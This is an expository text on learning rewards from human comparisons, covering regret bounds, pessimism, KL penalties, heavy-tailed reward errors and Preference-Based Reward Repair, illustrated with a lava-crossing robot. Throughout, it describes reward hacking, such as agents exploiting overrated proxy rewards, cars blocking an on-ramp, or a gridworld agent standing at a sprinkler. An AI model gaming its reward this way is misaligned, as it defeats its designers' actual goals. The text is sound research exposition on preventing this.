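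Alice's original proxy gave lava a weight of zero. It scores the dirt path correctly at −6, so the first bracket is 0. It scores the lava route at −5, so the middle bracket is −6 + 5 = −1. The lava route's true score is −16, so the last bracket is −5 + 16 = 11. The total is 10, the same regret as before.

Adding a constant to every learned return raises one outer bracket and lowers the other by the same amount, so the constant that comparisons leave undetermined does no harm here.

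The two error terms behave differently. The best policy is fixed before anyone collects data, so there is no reason to expect the learned reward to be unusually wrong about it. The robot chooses π̂ because its learned return is high, which can happen because the policy is good or because it is overrated. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize most. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that most documented cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too optimistic somewhere.

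### Coverage, and an error on one trajectory in a thousand

Training keeps the error small on the trajectories that people compared. The bound needs it to be small on the trajectories of π* and π̂. Coverage connects the two. If no trajectory is more than C times as likely under a policy as it is in the data, then

average error under the policy ≤ C × average error in the data.

Suppose that 99.9% of the trajectories in the data have a return of 1 and that the learned reward is exactly right about them. The other 0.1% have a return of −5, but the learned reward puts it at 5. The average error in the data is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. The robot now looks for the highest learned return, finds the 5, and goes there every time. It gets −5 when it could have had 1, so it loses 6. Its policy makes those trajectories 1,000 times as likely as they were in the data, and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 is exactly the error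 on its own trajectories. (The regret is 6 and not 10 because the middle bracket is 1 − 5 = −4.)

Ordinary testing would probably miss this. Among 1,000 new comparisons of trajectories drawn from the data, about two would include a faulty trajectory. If Alice answers by the Bradley–Terry model, the error raises the average loss on new comparisons from 0.692 to 0.700. The average squared error is a better warning because it is 0.1 instead of 0.01, but calculating it requires knowing the true reward.

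More generally, suppose a policy earns g less true reward than the best policy, and its trajectories make up a share δ of the data. If the learned reward overrates those trajectories by slightly more than g, the policy looks best, but the average error rises by only about δg. An average error of 0.01 therefore rules out a loss of 10 only if the policy's trajectories make up at least 0.1% of the data.

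A small enough average error guarantees a small regret if the data include every trajectory, but the required error quickly becomes impractically small as trajectories get longer. Suppose the robot collects data by moving at random in four directions, and every sequence of moves gives a different route. There are 4,096 routes of six steps, so an average error of 1/4,096 is enough to keep the regret below 1. For routes of 20 steps, the average error would have to be about one part in a trillion for the same guarantee.

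In the example, a better planner also makes the robot behave worse. A planner that samples 10 random trajectories and picks the one with the highest learned return hits the fault 1% of the time. One that samples 1,000 hits it 63% of the time, and one that samples 10,000 almost always does. In 2022, Pan and colleagues built a widely used set of reward-hacking test environments, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also test on. One example is a driving task where the proxy is the average speed of the traffic. A policy can score well by having cars block the on-ramp so that nobody slows the motorway down, though discovering this takes some skill.

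### A fitted reward can converge while its policy fails

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, judging coverage by counting whole trajectories is too pessimistic, because the robot can also learn about other routes over the same terrain from a comparison of two routes. The data need to cover the relevant features, but not every route.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this case for a fixed set of comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let z be the difference in features between the two options in a comparison, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the data. They measure the error in the fitted weights by

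√((ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w)),

which is the typical error in the predicted gap between two compared options. With n comparisons and d features, this error shrinks like √(d/n), with a further factor that corresponds to κ. In this sense the usual maximum likelihood fit converges.

The robot's policy need not improve as the number of comparisons, n, grows. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. In an invented example with three routes, Alice compares the dirt path with the corner of the lawn n − 1 times and with a gravel route once. Gravel is worse than the dirt path by 1, so there is a 27% chance that she picks it. If she does, the fitted value of gravel is as high as the limit on the weights allows, and the robot takes the gravel route from then on. The expected loss is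 about 0.27 whether n is a hundred or a million. The error measure above still goes to zero, because gravel appears in only one of the n comparisons, so an error of e in its value contributes e²/n under the square root.

#### Pessimism

The proposed remedy is pessimism, which is the worst-case planning of inverse reward design with a confidence set of weights in place of posterior samples. For linear rewards, a policy's worst-case score has a simple form:

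ŵ·(φ(π) − v) − f × √((φ(π) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ(π) − v)).

φ(π) is again the policy's average features, v is a fixed baseline, f is the radius of the confidence set and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse finite. The square root is the same kind of uncertainty measure that Dueling RL uses to choose comparisons, but here it penalises the policy.

The dirt path is the baseline, so it scores exactly zero. For the gravel route, f shrinks like 1/√n, but the square root grows like √n as gravel becomes a smaller part of the data, so the deduction stays about the same size. As long as the confidence set contains the true weights, the gravel route scores −1 or less, and the robot stays on the dirt path.

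Pessimism removes the dangerous term from the regret bound. A policy's pessimistic score is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The robot picks the policy with the highest score, so that policy's true value is at least the score of π*. The regret is then at most the gap between the true value of π* and its score, and this gap depends only on how well the data cover π*. Poor coverage of bad policies does not weaken the bound. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*, so if the comparisons never covered the best route, the robot still does about as well as the best route they did cover. In the four-option problem, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like 1/√n.

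The baseline v matters here for a similar reason as in inverse reward design. Suppose Alice has only compared the dirt path, with 6 dirt cells, and the corner route, with 5 dirt cells and 1 grass cell. Her answers depend only on the difference in value between a dirt cell and a grass cell. If v is zero, the robot is very unsure about both routes, because the data don't determine the value of a dirt cell by itself. Using the dirt path as v avoids this problem, because the robot then needs only the difference, which the data cover. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common features in the data as the baseline, which is close to the training baseline that worked best in Lavaland.

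The guarantee extends from single choices to trajectories, with features summed over the steps. It still assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the model of Alice's answers is right. A pessimist with the wrong link function, or with no grass sensor, computes a confidence set that may not contain the true weights. There is also no exact way to compute the set for neural networks, so Zhu and colleagues point to approximations, such as keeping the trained policy close to the original one. They see their analysis as a theoretical reason for the KL penalty.

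### Overoptimisation and the KL penalty

Suppose the true returns of the reference policy's routes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learned reward is correct for all but one in a thousand routes, and those have a true return of −5 and a learned return of 5. If the robot can choose freely among routes, the policy that maximises learned return minus β times the KL divergence gives each route a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r̂/β). Lowering β then has the following effect.

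| β | Share of faulty routes | Average learned return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 1.25 | 3.8% | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 24% | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 4.25 | −3.24 |

The table shows overoptimisation. The learned return rises all the way down, while the true return rises at first, because most of the reward is accurate, and then collapses as the robot puts more weight on the faulty routes. With a KL penalty of β = 1.25, the policy is better than both the reference policy and the policy under a weaker penalty. But the right β depends on the error, which the designer doesn't know, and the learned return doesn't show where the true return peaks.

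Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models in 2022. Zhu and colleagues summarise the result as the true reward first rising and then falling as the policy trained on the learned reward. They regard this as a practical example of the failure their theorem describes. The result is at least consistent with that explanation, although a rise followed by a fall can have other causes.

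The penalty also needs a decent reference policy, because if that policy barely moves the robot, staying close to it will keep the robot nearly still. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the penalty's success with language models relies on a reference policy that already performs well, which many robots don't have.

A penalty on a robot's actions can also miss large changes in where the robot goes. Suppose a trip takes 100 steps and only one, at a fork, determines whether the robot ends up in the lava. The reference policy takes the wrong branch once in a thousand trips. An otherwise identical policy that always takes it has a KL divergence from the reference of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 at the fork and zero elsewhere, which averages 0.07 per step. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed comparing the states that the two policies visit instead of their actions.

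### Heavy-tailed errors

That change would not remove a more basic weakness, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the learned reward U as the true utility V plus an error X, and ask how often X is extremely large under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

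Their first theorem states that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with an average learned reward as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. The proof is a recipe for building them. Pick a high threshold t and raise the chance of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. Rewards above t are worth at least t, so this adds about c or more to the average. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

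(c/t) × ln((c/t)/P(X > t)),

where P(X > t) is the chance under the reference policy. With c = 10, the cost depends on the tail as follows.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL cost if P(X > t) = 1/t³ | KL cost if P(X > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, raising the average by 10 always takes about 10 units of divergence. With the heavy tail, the divergence needed approaches zero as the threshold rises, because extreme values are not rare enough to require much divergence. Raising β does not help, because the penalty is β times the divergence and still approaches zero.

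Such a policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time but very occasionally does something that the learned reward hugely overrates. If the true utility is light-tailed, a divergence near zero can hardly change its average, so the person is no better off than with the reference policy even though the learned reward is enormous.

For whole policies, the theorem assumes that every action has only one possible outcome and that the return depends only on the final state. Both assumptions hold for text generation, where each action appends a piece of text and the reward model scores the finished response. They don't hold for a robot that may slip on the rim of the lava, so the theorem doesn't directly apply there.

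#### When the errors are light-tailed

If X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true utility of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues find the same division between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors when they drop the KL penalty and choose at random among all options whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, average true utility keeps increasing if the errors are light-tailed and independent, but under slightly stronger conditions, heavy-tailed errors leave it at its original value.

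Requiring the error to be independent of the true utility V is a strong condition. Suppose V follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learned reward is exact except for mediocre options, with V between −1 and 1. Each mediocre option's score has a wide random error that averages zero and has no heavy tail. The highest scores then nearly all belong to mediocre options with large positive errors, so the average true utility of options above the threshold is at most 1 in the limit as the threshold rises.

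The error in the β table also depends on true return, since the error of 10 occurs only on routes with a true return of −5. True return would recover at a β below about 0.12, because the bell curve has no upper bound. But the robot would then need routes so good that the reference policy produces them less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts. A guarantee about the limit is therefore of little use to a designer choosing a β for a real robot.

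#### Tests on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked at the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models for text, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were also light-tailed.

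Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for sequences with very high scores. The best one they found was very improbable, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35. Its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. Simply picking high-scoring texts raises average reward far more for the same divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a heavy tail could still exist. The two models tested were also fairly small, so the results are weak evidence about larger and newer ones.

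The finding doesn't explain why Gao's team saw overoptimisation even though these reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true utility are related, so text that exploits an error also tends to be worse. If so, a KL penalty alone doesn't explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does.

A designer can rule out heavy tails by capping the learned reward, but this is safe only if the true reward has no important extremes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would stop accounting for huge gains and losses. Similarly, if no trip can score below −10, Alice's robot would treat crossing five lava cells the same as crossing one.

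### Several imperfect sources of answers

So far the learned reward has been fixed while the robot optimises it. If the robot keeps asking questions as it learns, a wrong answer changes the reward, which changes the policy, which changes the trajectories that the next question is about. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how errors build up in this loop.

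In each of K rounds the robot runs its current policy once and a fixed reference policy once. M sources, which may be people or programs, each say which run is better. An ideal judge would prefer the robot's run with some probability p*, and source m does so with probability p^m. The total deviation of each source over all rounds has a limit:

Σ |p^m − p*| ≤ ω.

The deviations need not be random and may depend on everything that has happened before. Regret is the total shortfall, over all rounds, in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the robot's run.

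When the robot knows the dynamics, Shi and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order √(K/M) + ω, ignoring logarithms and the number of features. They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least the order of the larger of these two terms on some problem. The √(K/M) term comes from sampling noise and shrinks as more sources answer. The ω term is the accumulated error, which more sources don't reduce because they may all be wrong in the same way.

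The proof for ω uses two routes. One beats the reference run with probability ½ + ω/K and the other with probability ½, but every source always answers at random. Each answer is off by at most ω/K, so the total error stays within ω. The robot learns nothing from the answers, picks the worse route about half the time, and loses about ω/2.

Pooling all the answers as if they were unbiased can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case where this costs at least order ω√K, up to a maximum of K. The naive robot allows for random noise but not for bias, so its confidence set can exclude the truth, and its optimism then keeps it on the wrong policy for many rounds. For 10,000 rounds and four sources, the formulas without their constants give:

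| Average deviation per answer | ω | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for their algorithm | Naive pooling, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 10 | 50 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 50 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 5 percentage points | 500 | 500 | 550 | 10,000 |

The algorithm avoids the multiplication by giving less weight to comparisons that it was very uncertain about at the time it made them. A comparison unlike all earlier ones has a large influence on the fit, so a small bias in it does the most damage. When the sources are nearly ideal, the weights stay close to one and the algorithm loses little information.

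The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee may fail if the true value is higher. One reasonable choice is √(K/M), because below that level the sampling noise is at least as large as the bias.

A deviation of 5 percentage points is plausible. If one answer in ten is a coin flip, as Christiano's team assumed, and the link function leaves this out, then the predicted probability of every clear-cut answer is off by about that much. A constant deviation also makes ω grow in proportion to K, so no method can guarantee that the average regret per round goes to zero. The result is encouraging for sources whose errors shrink over time or occur only occasionally.

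If the robot must also learn the dynamics, the regret has another term that grows with √K and doesn't shrink with M, because having four people judge the same run gives the robot four opinions but only one observation of where each action led.

### An inexact model of the environment

The robot itself can also misread what happened. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026), the robot never sees its state directly. It uses noisy observations and a learned model of the environment and its own sensors to estimate the probability of being in each state. These probabilities, called its belief, are used to average the features of a trajectory, so an error in the model leads to errors in the belief, then the features, and finally the fitted reward.

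Suppose the robot's camera model is wrong, so that whenever the robot crosses a grass cell, it thinks there is a 50% chance the cell was dirt. It records the corner route as 5.5 dirt cells and 0.5 grass cells instead of 5 and 1. Alice still picks the dirt path over the corner route 73% of the time, which implies a gap in return of 1. The robot attributes the whole gap to half a cell of grass, so it concludes that grass is worse than dirt by 2. The true difference is 1, and more answers from Alice would not correct the error.

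As long as the robot keeps misreading grass in the same way, the two errors cancel and it predicts Alice's answers correctly. If someone fixed the camera model, only the reward error would remain, and the robot would accept a detour twice as long as before to avoid grass.

#### How errors in the belief build up

A belief depends on the belief before it, so errors can accumulate along a trajectory. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay limited if the environment forgets its past fast enough. Let a be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action, and b the smallest overlap between the observation probabilities in any two states. An overlap of 1 means identical probabilities, and 0 means that no outcome is possible in both. Define

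α = (1 − a)(4 − 3b).

If α is below 1, the expected error in the belief at any time is at most 1/(1 − α) times the error that the wrong model adds in a single step. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, α is 0.5, so the expected error is at most twice the single-step error. With a = 0.6, α is 1 and this bound is not guaranteed.

Alice's robot doesn't meet this condition. If it moves reliably from cell to cell, two distant starting cells never lead to the same next cell, so a is 0 and α is at least 1 whatever its sensors are like. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the robot's errors may well stay small even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too cautious for nearly deterministic environments.

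#### What more comparisons can fix

The error in the fitted weights then has three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons, N, and shrinks like 1/√N. The second comes from the error in the features, and the third from a regularisation term that the proof requires when the data cover some features poorly. With the recommended amount of regularisation, the second and third parts together are of order √ε, where ε bounds the average error in the belief along a trajectory, so halving them requires a belief four times as accurate. Once N reaches the order of 1/ε, more comparisons help little, and effort is better spent improving the model of the environment. Zolnouri and Cayci's simulations agree with this pattern.

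The theorem measures the error in the weights much as Zhu and colleagues do, so errors on features that seldom differed between the compared trajectories count for little. For a feature that never differed, such as lava on the original training map, the regularisation term alone is as large as the largest error that the assumed limit on the weights allows, so the theorem adds nothing to that limit. Zolnouri and Cayci leave the training of the policy to future work. Turning their result into a bound on regret would still require either comparisons that cover the policy the robot chooses or a pessimistic robot that avoids policies they don't cover.

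## Correcting a written reward with comparisons

A written reward and a comparison can each provide information that the other lacks. Alice wrote *a* = (−1, −3, 0) for the original training map, and inverse reward design left the robot undecided between *a* and *b* = (−1, −3, −10), with a small probability for *c* = (−1, −1, 0). Suppose the robot shows her the two routes on the test map, and she prefers the route with 8 dirt cells to the one with 3 dirt cells and 1 lava cell.

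| Weights | Probability before | Chance of this answer | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 44.9% | 0.7% | 0.67% |
| b | 44.9% | 99.3% | 99.18% |
| c | 10.2% | 0.7% | 0.15% |

After this one update, the average return of the lava route falls from −7.5 to −12.9, so even a robot that plans with average weights takes the detour. If the robot assumes that one answer in ten is chosen at random, *b* still rises to 93%.

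The answer contains no information about grass, since *a* and *c* predict it equally well. The robot's estimate for grass comes from the written reward, which made *a* 4.4 times as probable as *c*. If Alice had picked the lava route, the probability of *b* would have dropped to 0.5%, and the probability of *a* would have been 81%.

### Finding the right question

This example assumes that someone thought to show Alice lava. A robot with a list of candidate rewards can look for such questions itself, by calculating how much it expects to learn from each one. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, choose the question that maximises

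H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward).

H is entropy, the measure of unpredictability used earlier for Alice's answers. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is under the robot's current beliefs. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the robot knew the true reward, which is the part due to human error. Using the probabilities from before the comparison, three possible questions have the following scores in bits.

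| Routes to compare | Unpredictability | Part due to error | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dirt + 1 lava and 8 dirt | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| 6 dirt and 2 dirt + 2 grass | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Two different routes of 6 dirt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A robot that looked only for unpredictable answers would ask about the two dirt routes and learn nothing. Subtracting the second term makes it ask the lava question instead. But without *b* among the candidates, the lava question would also score zero, because *a* and *c* predict the same answer.

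#### Choosing between rewards

Mindermann and colleagues ask the designer to choose between reward functions instead of routes. The system offers a small set of candidate proxies, and the designer chooses one after looking at the behaviour each produces in the training environment. The system then updates its beliefs by inverse reward design and picks the next set.

Comparisons improve on a single written reward because the designer also judges behaviour she would never choose. In the paper's example, a designer trains a flight-booking agent until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She dislikes overnight flights but never says so, because the agent never picked one. The system then offers her two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One makes the agent buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other makes it buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice of the second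 reward shows that she would pay to avoid flying at night.

The same method works for lava if the training map has some. For example, a map could have three routes: one with 2 dirt cells, one with 3 dirt cells and 1 lava cell, and one with 8 dirt cells. The shortest route is best under *a*, *b* and *c*, so we learn nothing about lava if Alice writes any of them. The system could instead offer her the weights (0, 0, 1), which send the robot through the lava, and (1, 0, 0), which send it along the 8 dirt cells. Although both are terrible rewards, her choice between them is the same comparison as before and raises the probability of *b* to 99.2%.

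No set of proxies would help on the original training map, because it has no lava. Mindermann and colleagues give lava as an example of this limitation and suggest designing the training environments as well as the questions.

#### Small sets and single features

Inference also requires little computation when the sets are small, because the normalising constant sums over only the proxies in the question, and the system can solve the planning problem for each proxy in advance.

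An exhaustive search for a set of 5 proxies from a pool of 100 would have to score about 75 million sets. The researchers instead add one proxy at a time, always choosing the one that most increases the expected information, which requires scoring about 500 sets.

They also designed "feature queries", in which the designer adjusts the weights of one to three features while the others stay fixed. The system chooses which features to ask about and, in the full version, the values of the fixed weights. A designer may find this easier than comparing two rewards that differ in every weight.

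#### Tests with a simulated designer

The researchers used two simulated tasks. In one, an agent picks from 100 flights, each described by 20 numbers. In the other, an agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects and should stay near the hot ones. For most tests they gave the system a million candidate rewards, one of them correct, and let it ask 20 questions about a single training environment. They then measured regret in 100 new environments.

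Inverse reward design, which uses a single choice from the full set of options, did better at first because one choice from a large set gives more information. After as few as five questions, however, small sets chosen at random generalised better. This test used 10,000 candidates so that the full method could run exactly. Choosing the small sets for their expected information improved the results substantially, and the step-by-step search did as well as a search over 10,000 random sets. For feature queries, choosing both the free features and the fixed weights worked best.

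In another test, the true reward also depended on products of features, while the proxies in the questions were still only weighted sums of features. The system could recover this more complex reward because it infers from the behaviour each proxy produces, not from the proxy's form. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, its uncertainty became low but its regret in the new environments was still high.

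A program simulated the designer in every test. It made errors at exactly the rate assumed in the inference, and its accuracy did not fall as the sets grew, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The results support the method of choosing questions, but they don't show that people can answer those questions well.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Listing a million candidate rewards is feasible for 20 weights but not for a neural network. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from one written proxy and don't maintain a distribution over rewards. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), writes the true reward as

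r(s, a, s′) = r̂_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and g a correction. Some g always makes this equation true, so the form itself assumes nothing about the proxy. The gamble is that g will be simpler to learn than the whole reward. If Alice's only mistake is the lava weight, for example, g is −10 on lava and zero everywhere else.

PBRR starts with g = 0 and repeats four steps:

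1. It trains a policy on the current reward.
2. It runs this policy and a fixed reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. A person compares trajectories from the first policy with trajectories from the second.
4. It refits g to all the answers collected so far.

Nobody has to think of including lava in the comparisons, because a robot trained on Alice's proxy reward drives through it wherever that is shorter, and a reference policy that takes the detour provides the contrasting trajectory. The robot does have to train in an environment with lava, preferably a simulator.

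#### The three-term loss

Alice's answers don't determine the correction g by themselves. On the test map, her proxy scores the lava route 5 above the detour, while her answers put it 5 below. So g has to lower the lava route's score by 10 relative to the detour's, but it could do this by lowering the lava route's score, raising the detour's, or both.

PBRR uses a loss that favours lowering the rejected route. It first sorts the answers by whether the original proxy ranked the two trajectories in the same order as the person. With g(τ) for the total correction along a trajectory, and τ⁺ for the one that the person preferred, it minimises the sum of:

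- the usual Bradley–Terry loss for the corrected reward;
- λ₁ × the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over the pairs that the proxy ranked correctly;
- λ₂ × the average of g(τ⁺)² over the pairs that it ranked wrongly.

The second term discourages changes where the proxy already matches the person's preferences. The third discourages raising the reward of the preferred trajectory, so a correction that lowers the reward of the other trajectory is penalized less.

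Suppose Alice has answered enough comparisons to establish the gap of 5, and g is one number per terrain. The preferred route is the detour, which contains only dirt, so the third term pushes the correction for dirt to zero. The whole correction of −10 then goes to lava, and the repaired weights are (−1, −3, −10), exactly *b*. If we instead use the smallest corrections that give the same gap, as an ordinary penalty on large weights would, we get about +1.92 for dirt and −0.38 for lava, so the repaired weights are (0.92, −3, −0.38). These weights predict Alice's answers about the two routes just as well, but they make the robot collect dirt cells.

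The third term helps most when the proxy's errors are overestimates. Because they may not be, PBRR weakens both penalties as data accumulate. In the experiments, each λ was 10 divided by the number of pairs the proxy had ranked correctly.

#### When a few corrections are enough

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a simple problem in which PBRR needs only one comparison to find the best action. An agent chooses one of n actions. The proxy ranks a bad action first and the best action second, and the reference policy takes an action better than the bad one. One comparison moves the bad action below the reference action in the ranking, so the agent then chooses the best action. Comparing random pairs would take n/2 comparisons on average just to include the bad action.

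PBRR stops too early in a slightly different case. Suppose the second action on the proxy's list is better than the reference action but not the best available. The agent switches to it, and both the person and the proxy rank it above the reference action. Because the two rankings match, PBRR makes no further changes, and the agent never tries the best action.

### How reward repair performed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four of the reward-hacking environments that Pan and colleagues used. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons in each round of the loop.

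| Environment | What the proxy gets wrong | Reference policy | Answers per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Mitigation | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns, so restrictions stay high when infections are low | Imitates real government strategies | 6,241 |
| Glucose Monitoring | Rewards low treatment costs at the expense of a diabetic patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
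| Traffic Control | Rewards average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| AI Safety Gridworld | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Trained to water only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

A program sampled all the answers from the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. The answer counts are squares because the program compared every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other. A pandemic round uses only 79 runs of each policy, so its 6,241 answers contain much less information than answers about 6,241 independent pairs would. A person who took half a minute per answer would need 52 hours for that round.

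The researchers compared PBRR with five alternatives:

- optimising the unrepaired proxy while staying close to the states (or states and actions) that the reference policy visits;
- learning a reward from scratch, with a group of networks choosing the pairs on which they disagree most;
- learning a reward from scratch while staying close to the reference policy;
- residual reward modelling, which learns a correction with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss;
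- residual reward modelling while staying close to the reference policy.

The experiments used the true reward to tune the closeness penalty in three of these alternatives, an advantage PBRR didn't have. The main results average three runs with different random seeds.

After two rounds of answers, PBRR did significantly better than every alternative in three of the four environments. In the fourth, Traffic Control, it only matched learning from scratch. By the end of the preference budget, it equalled or beat every alternative in all four. It also clearly outperformed the reference policies.

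Three runs are few for methods this variable, so the researchers added six more and averaged the middle five of the nine results. PBRR was then significantly better than every alternative in at least one round in each environment except Traffic Control. That is a lenient standard, but from the second round onwards PBRR's average was always at least as high as any alternative's. Outside the gridworld, the nine-run comparison covered fewer rounds than the original experiment.

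#### Why the alternatives failed in the gridworld

In the gridworld, the agent earns true reward only on its first visit to each tomato. People preferred runs that visited more tomatoes, so after 1,800 answers, the method that learned from scratch rewarded every visit, and the agent stayed at one tomato.

In residual reward modelling, the comparisons covered only the agent's own runs, all of which headed for the sprinkler. The preferred runs passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward along that path, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid.

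When PBRR used the ordinary loss, the reference policy's runs usually won the comparisons, so the fit raised the reward for the three tomatoes that this policy watered, and the agent copied the policy. Replacing the three-term loss with the ordinary one lowered performance in all four environments. Adding the three-term loss to the residual methods made them as efficient as PBRR only in Traffic Control, which suggests that comparing with the reference policy added little in that environment.

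#### Training for longer on the repaired reward

A repaired reward should still work when used to train a new policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues retrained policies from new random starting points in Traffic Control, Pandemic Mitigation and Glucose Monitoring, and the new policies were again nearly optimal. Longer training gave the same or better results in the first two, but performance in Glucose Monitoring eventually got worse.

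This is probably because PBRR only corrects errors that its own policies find. A policy that trains for longer can reach errors that no comparison has covered, as a better planner did in the earlier example with one faulty trajectory in a thousand. The researchers recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. Training length therefore becomes a safety limit, but the limit can't be determined from the repaired reward.

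### What the theorems cover

PBRR's regret bound applies to a version of the algorithm that the researchers didn't use in the four environments. Like Dueling RL, that version keeps the set of policies that could still be optimal. It compares the current and reference policies only if both are in the set and their difference is uncertain enough. Otherwise, it compares the most uncertain pair of policies.

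A constant, C₁, sets the threshold for the second check. With C₁ = 5, the algorithm keeps the reference comparison if its uncertainty is more than a fifth of the largest uncertainty among the available comparisons. The regret bound is then C₁ times the Dueling RL bound, under the same assumptions of linear returns and Bradley–Terry answers. In the main experiments, C₁ was set to 0, which turns off the extra exploration, because finding the most uncertain pair is intractable in environments this complex.

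The researchers ran the full version on three random problems with 6 states, 3 actions and 4 steps. Over 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T. They had to use a much narrower confidence set than the theorem requires, because the required one would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible number of rounds. The test therefore supports the growth rate but not the constants in the bound.

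A separate theorem covers C₁ = 0. It concludes that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The assumptions are strong:

- The person never errs, and judges trajectories by their regret (the model that Knox's team proposed for clips).
- The comparisons include every trajectory that either policy can produce.
- The repaired reward reproduces every answer, and the fit also uses the regret model.
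- The two penalties fade to zero.
- All trajectories start in the same state.

The proof starts with a policy that is optimal under the repaired reward. The policy has no regret under this reward, so each of its runs ranks at least as high under it as every reference run. The repaired reward's ranking matches the person's on every pair, so the person also ranks the policy's runs at least as high. The policy's average regret is therefore no higher than the reference policy's.

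*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as doing worse than the base policy, so this result rules hacking out. It doesn't guarantee the best policy, as shown by the problem in which PBRR stops too early. The experiments also break the first assumption, since the simulated answers were noisy and depended on returns. In the gridworld, slightly noisier answers had no effect, but performance fell when the noise parameter was doubled, which lowers a 90% chance of a correct answer to 75%.

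### Residual reward models

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use the same sum of a known reward and a learned correction, mainly to reduce the number of comparisons needed in robotics. The known reward can be a handwritten formula, code from a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations. A neural network learns the correction with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and takes the known reward's value as one of its inputs.

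The method's derivation uses Bayes' rule and assumes that the true reward follows a bell curve centred on the written one. It therefore treats Alice's zero weight for lava as a best guess, as trustworthy as her weight for dirt, whereas inverse reward design treats the lava weight as unknown.

In practice the correction must lie between −1 and 1 at each step. This bound keeps learning stable but limits which errors the correction can fix. If the correction to Alice's proxy depends only on terrain, the reward for lava can fall no lower than −1, and the robot will take the detour only if the correction also reduces the penalty for dirt to less than 0.2 per cell. The method rescales written rewards that vary too widely, but the correction could still be too small to penalize a single disastrous terrain enough.

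Cao and colleagues ran experiments on eight simulated tasks, with ten seeds each, and had a program answer the comparisons. Starting from a written reward gave clearly better results than PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. In the robot-arm tasks used to test the parts separately, training on the written reward alone never passed 60% success, while adding the correction raised it to 100%. The written reward also helped when some answers were wrong, as in a task where the arm presses a button.

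| Method | Success with 10% wrong answers | Success with 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| With a handwritten reward | 98.8% | 46.0% |
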